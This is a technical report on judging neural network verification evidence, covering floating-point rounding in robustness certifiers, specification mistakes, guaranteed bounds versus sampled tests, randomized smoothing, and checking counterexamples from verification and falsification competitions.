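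Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. It used exact arithmetic, but assumed that the network did too. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray searched around the certified test images and found no image within the standard distance that the deployed network classified differently. Murray then altered the weights of the handwritten-digit classifier to amplify rounding. Its accuracy barely changed, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates. On an altered classifier for colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. Rounding is therefore a much greater concern when an organisation receives a network from someone it doesn't trust.

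Murray also developed a certifier that allows for rounding. The original certifier compares the margin at an input x₀ with L × ε, where L limits how fast the margin can change and ε is the size of the allowed input change. The new one adds an allowance d for rounding anywhere in the region:

**margin at x₀ > L × ε + d**

If the margin is 1.5, L is 4 and ε is 0.3, the original check succeeds because 1.5 exceeds 1.2. The new check also succeeds with a rounding allowance of 0.1, but fails with an allowance of 0.5. The number of certificates lost in this way measures the drawback of covering floating-point arithmetic. Murray could recover some of them by running the network at higher precision before deployment and using the measurements to reduce d.

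| Classifier | Certified, real arithmetic | Certified, floating point | Floating point with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST (digits)** | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| **Fashion MNIST (clothing)** | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| **EMNIST, 62 classes (characters)** | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| **EMNIST, 47 classes (characters)** | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| **HIGGS (particle physics)** | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
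| **CIFAR-10 (photographs)** | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

These results are for single precision, and the method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. The certifier handles only ReLU networks with fully connected layers, and the theory doesn't cover combined operations or specialised hardware. Murray proved the theory in a proof assistant, but the certifier is a separate Python program without a formal proof.

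Another approach is to translate the network into C and verify the code that will run. Manino and colleagues illustrate the benefit with SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1). In real arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. A verifier that works on the C code can detect this drop.

However, current software verifiers settle few such questions. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, 11% of the verdicts were correct, 3% were incorrect and the rest were inconclusive. Most of the errors were false alarms, which would not lead to a wrongful pass. The exception was PeSCo, which reported 34 proofs, 10 of them false. ESBMC made no errors but settled only 162 of the 912 cases. Networks with a few hundred neurons were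 near the limit of what these tools could handle.

Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, rounds its bounds safely on GPUs. It gave no wrong answers on their nine requirements but settled only two of them. PyRAT can round safely only on CPUs, where it settled one.

Integer arithmetic avoids the ordering problem because whole numbers have the same sum in any order, as long as the total fits in the available space. Converting a network to integers, where feasible, may be easier than analysing every possible rounding error, but the organisation then needs a verifier for the integer network.

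If the network stays in floating point, the organisation can combine a proof about real-number arithmetic with a separate bound on rounding error. If a verifier proves that the real-number margin is at least b throughout C, and someone proves that rounding in the deployed system changes the margin by at most d, then the deployed margin is at least b − d. With b = 0.2 and d = 0.001, the deployed margin is at least 0.199, so the property still holds. A proof that the real-number margin is positive, with no specific lower bound, doesn't establish that the margin stays positive after rounding.

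### From the verified file to the running system

The verified model and the deployed system can differ in more than arithmetic. DO-333 addresses a similar problem in conventional software. A developer who proves a property of the source code and wants to rely on it for the executable program must also verify that the translation preserved the property, because the compiler might have changed the program's behaviour.

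Developers usually train a neural network in one framework, export it to an ONNX file for the verifier and compile it for the target hardware. Cordeiro and colleagues describe conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified. The format also lacks a precise mathematical definition of what each layer does, so two programs can interpret the same file differently. Some runtimes also merge layers to save time. If engineers retrain or compress the network after verification, the proof no longer applies.

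What a proof covers also depends on the software around the network. Suppose a temperature sensor feeds a network, and the surrounding code divides each reading by 100. A proof for network inputs from 0.2 to 0.8 then covers temperatures from 20 to 80 degrees. If a later update divides by 120 instead, the same proof covers 24 to 96 degrees. It no longer covers readings from 20 to 24 degrees, even though the network hasn't changed.

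Cordeiro and colleagues propose dividing the argument into three proofs. The first shows that the network has a certain property, the second that this property still holds once the surrounding code converts the inputs and outputs, and the third that the complete program meets its own requirement. A neural network verifier supplies only the first.

### Regions that leave inputs out

Even a correct proof about the running system covers only the inputs in C. When a network has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, an engineer can often write down the whole operating domain. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, take five measurements about two aircraft. One requirement is that they must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. But someone still has to turn "directly ahead" into a range of angles. If that range is 3 degrees on either side,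 the proof gives no guarantee about an aircraft at 5 degrees.

Images are harder because no formula describes everything a camera may capture. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that specifications usually approximate this set with small regions around the images in a dataset. Murray's 95.50% on MNIST thus represents 9,550 separate certificates, each covering one test image and the small region around it. A newly written digit will usually lie outside all of these regions. An organisation can report that those 9,550 requirements passed, but it needs a statistical argument to conclude that the classifier is stable on 95.50% of all future digits. Since Murray's check takes only milliseconds, the organisation could also run it on each new image as it arrives.

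An input region that is too large does less harm than one that is too small. Suppose an input encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, and the specification allows every value from 0 to 1. A proof over that range covers both real answers, so it still justifies a pass. The extra values can only make the proof harder or produce a violation at a meaningless input such as 0.4. If the specification left out "yes", a proof could succeed without covering half of the possible answers.

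The region can also be empty by mistake. If a typing error sets an input's lower limit above its upper limit, no input satisfies both, so the verifier will correctly report no violations, whatever the requirement. Checking whether one normal input falls inside the region is enough to expose the error.

### Formulas that prove the wrong thing

A small mistake in a query, which describes the violation, can lead the verifier to report a proof even though the requirement is false. In the earlier example, the classifier must answer "cat", so it violates the requirement if "dog" or "fox" scores at least as high. Suppose the engineer writes "and" instead of "or" in the query. An image that scores 3.0 for cat, 3.2 for dog and 1.9 for fox violates the requirement but doesn't match the query. If no image makes both wrong labels score at least as high as "cat", the verifier reports a proof, which is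 correct for the query as written.

Such mistakes are easy to miss in a long file. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an image-robustness specification that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in the older version of the field's query language. They recommend languages such as CAISAR and Vehicle, in which an engineer writes a shorter specification and a program translates it into queries. The organisation then has to trust the translation program too. It can also test the formula by submitting a network it knows is faulty. If the verifier reports a proof for that network, the formula, the region or the tool is at fault.

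A formula can also be correctly written but weaker than the requirement. Many robustness formulas state only that the answer must not change near x₀, so a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout that region satisfies them. On the HIGGS data, Murray's floating-point certifier certified 76.76% of 500,000 test cases as stable, but only 59.13% were both stable and correctly classified. In about 88,000 cases, the network's answer was therefore provably stable but wrong. If the requirement is that the answer be correct, the formula has to compare the network's output with the correct label.

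### Checklist for a pass

The organisation should decide what evidence it will accept for each item before it sees the verifier's result. Some of that evidence, such as a soundness test or a review of the formula, will fall short of proof, and the organisation should record where it does.

| Item | Evidence needed for a pass | Verdict if the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Method** | A soundness argument that covers the settings and layer types used | Inconclusive |
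| **Implementation** | A proof log accepted by an independent checker, or soundness tests of the same version on the same layer types | Inconclusive |
| **Arithmetic** | A proof about the deployed arithmetic, or a proven margin larger than the possible rounding error | Inconclusive for the deployed system |
| **Software** | Evidence that conversion, compilation and surrounding code preserve the property, and that the deployed network is the verified one | Inconclusive for the deployed system |
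| **Region** | An argument that C contains every encoded input in the operating domain | Inconclusive for the full operating domain |
| **Formula** | A review against the written requirement, and test queries with known answers | Inconclusive for the written requirement |

A missing item never justifies a fail, because it doesn't show that any input violates the requirement. If the method and implementation are sound, the proof may still justify a pass on a narrower requirement. For example, a proof for the temperature network might cover 20 to 80 degrees, while the operating domain is 0 to 80. The organisation can record a pass for "20 to 80 degrees" and an inconclusive verdict for "0 to 80 degrees". If it records only the pass, it should state the narrower range in the requirement itself so that later readers don't overlook it.

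## Guaranteed bounds and sampled tests

A verifier calculates a number that provably lies below every margin in the region C, whereas a test gives the margin at one input in C. An organisation often has both results for the same requirement. The smallest margin in C, which is what the organisation wants to know, lies between them.

### The inequality behind the verdicts

Let m be the smallest margin in C, L the verifier's guaranteed lower bound, and S the smallest margin in any test. L cannot exceed any margin in C, so it cannot exceed m. Every test uses an input from C, so no test can give a margin below m. Therefore

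**L ≤ m ≤ S**

The requirement holds exactly when m is positive, which leads to the three verdicts:

- If L > 0, then m is also positive, and the requirement can pass.
- If S ≤ 0, then m is zero or negative, and the requirement can fail.
- If L ≤ 0 and S > 0, then m could lie on either side of zero, and the verdict is inconclusive.

If L is positive while S is zero or negative, there has been a mistake, such as a faulty verifier, a test input outside C, or computing L and S on different versions of the network.

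Researchers routinely apply the first rule. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) counts an image as certified only if the lower bounds on its margins against all other labels are positive.

For x between −1 and 1, the two small networks used earlier have the margins 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) (Network A) and 0.5 − ReLU(x) (Network B). Interval arithmetic gives L = −0.5 for both. If an engineer tests x = −0.6, 0.1 and 0.4, S is 0.9 for Network A and 0.1 for Network B, so both verdicts are inconclusive. A fourth test at x = 0.8 lowers S to 0.7 for Network A and −0.3 for Network B, so Network B fails. Network A stays inconclusive, however many tests the engineer adds, until a better method, such as the linear relaxation, raises L to 0.5.

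Each new test either lowers S or leaves it unchanged. Testing cannot give L, because the margin might drop between the tested inputs, except in two cases. In the first, C contains few enough inputs for an engineer to test them all, so S equals m. The second requires a proven limit K on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If every input in C lies within a distance r of a tested one, then S − K × r is a guaranteed lower bound. For Network A, K is 1. Eleven evenly spaced tests from −1 to 1 put every input within 0.1 of a test and give S = 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.4 everywhere. This method rarely helps with images, which have too many pixel values for such a grid.

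The sampling tool SobolBox uses S as if it were L, and the competition shows what can happen as a result. One 2025 benchmark had 1,080 requirements on small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs each. α,β-CROWN proved 433 and refuted the other 647, but SobolBox reported that 795 held. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, Kaulen and colleagues counted 382 of those 795 answers (48%) as wrong.

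### What a clean run of tests establishes

Suppose that one input in 100,000 violates a requirement and an engineer tests 100,000 inputs chosen at random. Each test misses the violations with probability 0.99999, so the probability that all of them do is

**0.99999^100,000 ≈ 0.37**

More than a third of the time, the engineer would therefore see no failures, even though the requirement is false. With 300,000 tests, the probability of missing every failure is still about 5%.

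The same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p, then n independent tests all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% means that if the rate were 3/n or higher, all n tests would succeed at most 5% of the time. For example, 100,000 tests without a failure support a limit of 3 in 100,000, while a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million such tests.

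The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that nobody has adjusted the system to pass them. If engineers retrain the network after finding failures and then rerun the same inputs, a run without failures no longer supports the 3/n limit.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using upper limits on a classifier's error rate in the risk analysis of the whole system. They stress that the data must match the intended operating domain, and suggest separate distributions for a Californian highway and an old Italian city. A million highway tests without a failure would not support a 3/n limit in the city, and would be even weaker evidence about inputs that an attacker picks because they cause failures.

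A low failure rate does not show that the requirement holds, because a single violating image would make it false. The image region described at the start of the report contains up to 3^3072 images. If the engineer draws 100,000 of them uniformly and finds no violation, the number of violating images could still have 1,462 digits under the 3/n limit.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

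Researchers apply the same inequality to whole datasets. For each test image, the requirement is that the classifier give the correct label for every image within a distance ε. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves this. Accuracy under attack is the share for which an attack finds no violation. The true share lies between them:

**certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack**

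*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The proofs used α,β-CROWN, and the tests used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The paper compares networks trained only to resist attacks with networks of the same design that were also trained to make their resistance provable. This second group was trained partly with interval bounds, which keeps a verifier's bounds tight.

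| Network and allowed pixel change | Certified (pass) | Accuracy under attack | Fail | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained for proofs, 2/255** | 65.08% | 68.39% | 31.61% | 3.31% |
| **Trained against attacks, 2/255** | about 0% | 72.41% | 27.59% | about 72% |
| **Trained for proofs, 8/255** | 35.84% | 36.69% | 63.31% | 0.85% |
| **Trained against attacks, 8/255** | about 0% | 41.99% | 58.01% | about 42% |

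The fails include images that the network mislabels without any change, which make up 20.79% of the test images in the first row.

At 2/255, the network trained against attacks might be more robust, since its true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.41%, but an assessor could record almost no passes for it. The assessor could reach a verdict on nearly every image for the network trained for proofs, though its ordinary accuracy is 79.21%, compared with 88.67% for the network trained against attacks.

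The "about 0%" is itself a sampled result. Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it proved none of them. If those ten were typical, the exact form of the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 26% on the share of images that are provable.

The inequality holds only when all the figures describe the same network, images and ε. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists accuracies under attack of 27–64% for robust CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list at that ε is 40.39%, for a network with a specialised design. The 40.39% and 64% figures come from different networks, so the difference between them does not give the share of inconclusive verdicts.

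Certified accuracy, like Murray's percentages in the previous section, depends on which images the researchers used. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out that researchers commonly tune training settings on the test images. When the three tuned on separate images, results on the test images were always worse. The earlier certificates remain valid, but the reported percentages overstate the share of new images that would receive one. They also found that progress at larger distances such as 8/255 has stalled, and some of the oldest training methods are still competitive.

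### Randomized smoothing

Random samples can support a claim about every input in a region if a theorem connects the samples to the claim. The best-known example is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that researchers now use for this method. The method turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f is most likely to give an image after random noise has altered it.

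Suppose that f answers "cat" with probability p on noisy copies of an image x₀, where p is more than one half. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. The theorem states that g answers "cat" for every image within a distance R of x₀, where

**R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)**

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, whereas the earlier examples limited each pixel value separately.

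The proof bounds how far p, the probability of "cat", can fall when the image moves by a distance d. In the worst case, the boundary between "cat" and the other labels is flat and perpendicular to the direction of movement. The probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses σ = 0.25, 10,000 noisy copies per image and an error probability of 0.1%. If f classifies 8,450 of the copies as "cat", the observed share of 0.845 would give R = 0.254. Because the true p may be lower, the method instead uses a lower confidence limit of about 0.834, which gives R = 0.242. The image is therefore not certified at a distance of 0.25,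 although the observed share would have certified it. If the lower limit is below one half, the classifier abstains, and the verdict is inconclusive.

The sample size also limits R. Even if f classifies all 10,000 copies as "cat", the lower limit is 0.9993 and R is only about 0.80.

Unlike a verifier's proof, a smoothing certificate can be wrong, with at most a stated probability. Over 10,000 images, an error probability of 0.1% allows an average of up to ten false certificates. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier g, not the underlying classifier f. An organisation that certifies g but deploys f to save computing time has no certificate for the deployed system. If it deploys g, each answer takes many random runs of f, so the system may sometimes abstain or return a different label.

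This method scales better because the theorem assumes nothing about the structure of f. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a distance of 0.5 on ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs in 1,000 categories, when no other certified method could handle it. The share fell to 37% at a distance of 1.0, enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes an ImageNet certification method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than methods built on diffusion models, though those methods certify more images.

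### Conformal verification

Conformal methods also start from random samples, but their guarantee covers only the next input. In the simplest version, an engineer draws n inputs at random and records the smallest margin S. If the next input comes from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to have the smallest margin. The next margin therefore falls below S with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With 999 tests and a positive S, the next input violates the requirement with probability at most 0.1%.

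That probability is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. An unlucky sample can miss a larger group of failures, so the 3/n rule sets a limit about three times as high to give 95% confidence in the particular sample.

NNV's statistical method for larger networks is a more elaborate conformal method. In the 2025 competition, NNV reported that 190 of the 200 requirements in the CIFAR-100 benchmark held, while α,β-CROWN proved 100. But α,β-CROWN also found counterexamples to 29 requirements, so the two tools disagreed on at least 19. When the organisers allowed the small tolerance, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as incorrect. Kaulen and colleagues do not record whether the conformal method produced those answers. The competition has only one category for "holds", so its results do not distinguish proofs from probabilistic guarantees. An organisation should record whether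 it has a proof or a probabilistic guarantee.

### An estimate mistaken for a bound

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an input can move before the classifier's answer changes. The score starts from the same valid guarantee as the certifier that Murray tested. For example, if the margin at x₀ is 1.5 and its maximum slope is 5, the answer cannot change within a distance of 1.5/5 = 0.3 from x₀.

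The steepest slope is hard to find. CLEVER samples batches of points around x₀, calculates the slope at each point and keeps the steepest in each batch. It then fits a statistical distribution to these maxima and uses the distribution's upper end as its estimate of the steepest slope. If the estimate is 3 when the true maximum is 5, the score is 1.5/3 = 0.5, but the correct bound is 1.5/5 = 0.3, so a counterexample could exist at a distance of 0.35.

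Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample adds a step in front of a vulnerable network that rounds each input value up to the next of, say, 255 levels. The network remains about as vulnerable as before, but its output is now flat between the levels. The sampled slopes are therefore almost certainly all zero, and CLEVER gives the highest possible score.

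The underlying theorem does not apply to a function with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump in the example with a very steep ramp. The theorem then applies, but if the ramps are narrow enough, random samples will almost never land on one. He also noted that rounding inside an ordinary computer can cause similar errors with no warning to the user.

Some of CLEVER's developers, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), replied in the same year with *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They argued that a network's designers know about such a rounding step and can ignore it when they calculate slopes. Weng and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet classifier with 100 images. Reducing the images to fewer brightness levels no longer raised the score, which fell from 0.142 to 0.102 for the second most likely label. This answers the objection for a known rounding step, but the score is still an estimate,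 not a guaranteed bound, and the paper calls it an "estimated lower bound".

They also observed that the average scores were lower than the average distances at which an attack succeeded, for example 0.057 against 0.310. A true lower bound would be below the attack distance, but an estimate that is too high could be as well. An attack that succeeds at 0.310 shows only that a violation exists at that distance, and there might be another at 0.04, which is below the score of 0.057.

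### What an assessor can write

The table gives the strongest statement that each kind of evidence supports, with the verdict on a requirement that covers every input in C.

| Evidence | Strongest justified statement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Guaranteed bound above zero** | "The property holds for every input in C." | Pass |
| **Valid test with a margin of zero or less** | "The property fails at this input." | Fail |
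| **100,000 clean random tests** | "With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 100,000 inputs drawn this way violate the property." | Inconclusive |
| **Attack that finds nothing** | "This attack, with these settings, found no violation." | Inconclusive |
| **Smoothing certificate** | "The smoothed classifier gives this label throughout the region. The procedure issues a false certificate with probability at most 0.1%." | Pass only if the requirement concerns the smoothed classifier and accepts that error probability |
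| **Conformal result from 999 clean tests** | "The next input drawn this way violates the property with probability at most 0.1%." | Inconclusive |
| **CLEVER score** | "The estimated safe distance is 0.5." | Inconclusive |

If an organisation wants to accept a smoothing certificate as a pass, it should write the error probability into the requirement before seeing any results. The other probabilistic statements can justify a pass only on a different requirement, such as one that sets a maximum failure rate.

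### Systems too large to certify

The number of parameters (adjustable values) in a network does not by itself determine whether a proof is possible. The 2025 competition included networks with up to 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled every requirement on some of the largest.

| Benchmark (2025) | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VGG16 image classifier** | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
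| **Image generators with a built-in check** | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| **CIFAR-100 classifiers** | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| **Vision transformers** | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| **Sentence classifiers** | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

The results in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because some of the VGG16 requirements let only a single pixel change and the image generators have only five inputs. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but α,β-CROWN left 75 of their 200 requirements undecided. The transformers' designers had already made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard type of layer to make proofs easier.

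Computing time limits verification even for small networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos needed 1,311 hours to verify the CIFAR-10 networks from one training method at a perturbation radius of 2/255, and 1,585 hours for the networks from another. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced these totals to 208 and 227 hours without changing which networks offered the best trade-offs.

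Large language models use the same basic design as vision transformers but have billions of parameters. In the 2025 competition, the sentence classifiers came closest to such models. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. If the language model converts a harmful sentence into numbers outside the verified region, the proof doesn't apply to that sentence.

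Testing every input instead is infeasible. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads), the number of possible 100-token prompts has 470 digits. Suppose a company requires that its chatbot never reveal a customer's password, whatever the user types. One prompt that extracts a password would justify a fail verdict. If the company tries a million random prompts from its usage logs without a leak, it can state with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million such prompts cause one. The verdict remains inconclusive, and more tests of the same kind without a leak would only lower that bound.

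The company may have more success with a proof about a simpler part of the system. If it can prove that the chatbot cannot access the password database, directly or through other software, the chatbot cannot reveal a password from it, and nobody has to verify the language model. The paper that proposed the sentence benchmark suggests a related use for small verified networks, which could filter what reaches a larger model.

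## Checking a counterexample before recording a fail

A single input that violates a requirement justifies a fail. Checking such an input usually takes far less time than finding it, and is necessary because the falsifier may have searched a simplified copy of the system, run it on different hardware, or used a formula that doesn't match the written requirement.

### Gradient attacks on networks

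A falsifier usually attacks a neural network with projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates how the margin changes as each input value rises, then moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the margin. It returns any value that has left C to the nearest limit, and repeats the process.

Network B from the earlier sections has the margin h(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. If the attack starts at x = 0.1 and takes steps of 0.3, the margin falls from 0.4 to 0.1 at x = 0.4 and to −0.2 at x = 0.7, which is a violation. If it starts at x = −0.4, where the margin is flat, it has no direction to follow and never moves.

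Half of C is flat in this way, which is why attacks restart from many random inputs. The chance that ten random starts all land in the flat half is about 1 in 1,000. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the designers of the competition's vision transformer benchmark used 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each to filter out requirements with easy violations.

### Robustness scores for control systems

A requirement on a control system usually concerns a whole run. Engineers write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds". The input x then consists of the starting state and every command during the run, and the falsifier simulates the system on that input.

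To distinguish a near miss from a comfortable run, the falsifier calculates a robustness score, which serves as the margin h(x). (This is a different use of "robustness" from a classifier's resistance to small input changes.) The score follows the structure of the requirement:

- For "always A", it is the lowest score of A at any moment.
- For "A at some moment", it is the highest score of A at any moment.
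- For "A and B", it is the lower of the two scores.
- For "if A, then B", it is the higher of B's score and minus A's score.

A negative score means the run violates the requirement. The falsifier looks for the input with the lowest score and stops when it finds a negative one.

A braking example shows the benefit of checking a counterexample. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a car with a neural network controller follows another car that suddenly brakes. For the next 5 seconds, the distance between them must be at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed in metres per second.

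Suppose the front car is travelling at 32 m/s and slows by 2 m/s every second, while a faulty controller keeps the following car at 30 m/s. The required distance is then 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 metres. If the cars start g metres apart, the distance between them after t seconds is g + 2t − t². Over the 5 seconds, this distance is smallest at the end, at g − 15, so the robustness score is g − 67. The requirement covers starting distances from 60 to 80 metres.

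| Starting distance | Distance after 5 seconds | Required distance | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **78 m** | 63 m | 52 m | 11 |
| **72 m** | 57 m | 52 m | 5 |
| **64 m** | 49 m | 52 m | −3 |

The first two runs both satisfy the requirement, so pass/fail results alone would not help the falsifier choose between them. The scores show that shorter starting distances are worse, and the third run violates the requirement.

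A score can also hide changes in one signal when another signal has much larger numbers. Suppose a car's speed must stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds if its engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. If the engine reaches 3,200 rpm and the car reaches a speed of 49, the score is the higher of 200 and 1, which is 200. If the car reaches only 20, the second number rises to 30 but the score is still 200. The falsifier ForeSee avoids comparing the engine and speed scores directly.

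The *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares falsifiers on requirements like this one. Each tool made ten attempts at a requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table gives the number of successful attempts on a model of an automatic transmission and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those attempts.

| Requirement | Random testing | ForeSee |
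|---|---|---|
| **Speed below 120 for 20 seconds** | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 (473) |
| **After a shift into first gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds** | 1 of 10 (923) | 10 of 10 (34) |
| **Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds** | 10 of 10 (8) | 7 of 10 (52) |
| **If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed below 50 for the first 8 seconds** | 10 of 10 (251) | 10 of 10 (252) |

All four requirements are false. Guided search did much better than random testing on the first two, but random testing did better on the third and equally well on the fourth, where ForeSee's treatment of differently sized numbers should have helped. In the first row, ten random searches found no counterexample, so the verdict was inconclusive.

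Other tools choose the next input differently. CRLFal trains an agent by reinforcement learning. It found a violation of the first requirement in all ten attempts, after an average of 31 simulations, although its input signals had to follow a more restricted format. GLLMPro gives the language model GPT-5 the requirement and the scores so far, and prompts it for new inputs. An assessor doesn't have to trust any of these methods, because they can check the reported input without knowing how the tool found it.

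### The region and the written property

The assessor should first compare each input value with the limits of C. In the braking example, a starting distance of 64 metres is within the stated range of 60 to 80 metres. In the benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the cars start between 79 and 100 metres apart, so the same run would not count against that benchmark's requirement.

Rounding can make a valid input look invalid. One of the fuel-control requirements in the falsification competition covers throttle angles below 61.2 degrees. The validator rejected violations from the tool ARIsTEO because they contained an angle of exactly 61.2. Khandait and colleagues found that the real angles were always slightly below the limit. They had been rounded on export because the file format allowed only a few digits, to keep files small. An organisation should store the exact input, even if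 it shows a rounded version in its reports.

Next, the assessor should recalculate the output from the input, instead of copying it from the tool, and check whether it violates the requirement as people wrote it. In the 2025 neural network competition, some counterexample files left out the network's output or gave a different value from the organisers' software, so the organisers discarded all reported outputs and recalculated them from the inputs.

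With a starting distance of 67 metres, the braking example ends at exactly 52 metres. The benchmark requires at least 52 metres, so this run satisfies the requirement, but a falsifier that treats a score of zero as a violation would report a counterexample.

Checking a run only at separate moments can cause a similar mistake. The falsifier FalCAuN does this, so if a requirement says that something must happen at some point, and it happens between two of those moments, FalCAuN may report a violation that never occurred. The validator failed to confirm some of FalCAuN's results for this reason.

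### Replay on the system under assessment

Falsifiers often look for violations in a substitute for the real system. ARIsTEO is designed for models that take hours to simulate once, so it builds a faster approximation and searches that. When it finds a violation, it runs the same input on the original model. If the original model meets the requirement, the counterexample is spurious, and ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation, much as a verifier refines a loose relaxation.

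Even the original model may differ from the deployed system. Suppose a verifier finds that an image classifier fails when one pixel has a brightness of 117.4. Ordinary image files store brightness as whole numbers, so the complete system would receive 117, and the violation might disappear. If the requirement concerns the network alone, the counterexample justifies a fail. If it concerns the complete system, the assessor has to run actual image files through the deployed software, and the verdict stays inconclusive until one causes a violation.

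For others to repeat the replay, the record must include the exact input, the versions of the network and surrounding software, the hardware, any random seed, and the margin the assessor observed.

### Violations as small as rounding errors

When tools in the neural network verification competition return conflicting results, the tool that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. This rule is sensible because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, whereas most verifiers don't produce a proof that a property holds that others can check.

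Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers had not seen this in earlier years and attributed it to floating-point rounding. They published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on the organisers' machine. The other also accepted inputs that came within one millionth (1e-6) of a violation.

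The choice barely affected the ranking, in which only fifth and sixth place changed, but it had a large effect on the number of errors in the regular track:

| Tool | Errors, zero tolerance | Errors, 1e-6 tolerance | Credited "holds" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SobolBox** | 55 | 437 | 1,122 → 740 |
| **CORA** | 2 | 20 | 926 → 908 |
| **NNV** | 0 | 19 | 747 → 728 |
| **NeuralSAT** | 5 | 17 | 1,382 → 1,370 |
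| **PyRAT** | 0 | 2 | 1,074 → 1,072 |
| **nnenum** | 0 | 0 | 810 → 810 |
| **α,β-CROWN** | 0 | 0 | 1,493 → 1,493 |

In every row, errors rose by exactly as much as credited "holds" answers fell. SobolBox, for example, gained 382 errors and lost 382 credited answers. Each answer changed because another tool had reported a counterexample very close to the boundary. With zero tolerance, that input did not violate the property on the organisers' machine, so it could not overturn the "holds" answer. With the tolerance, it counted as valid and the "holds" answer became an error.

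The number of credited violations did not change for any tool, so the zero-tolerance scoring seems to have credited both answers on these requirements, although a requirement can't be both true and false. That is acceptable in a contest, but an assessor who receives two such answers should record an inconclusive verdict because the conflict is unresolved.

The higher error counts may be too high. Many errors are to be expected from SobolBox, because its "holds" answers rest on sampling. But if the smallest margin in C is 0.0000005, the requirement is true and a sound verifier may prove it. The tolerance would still accept the input with that margin as a violation and count the correct proof as an error. PyRAT's developers designed it to allow for rounding, so its two additional errors could be of this kind, but we can't tell from the published totals.

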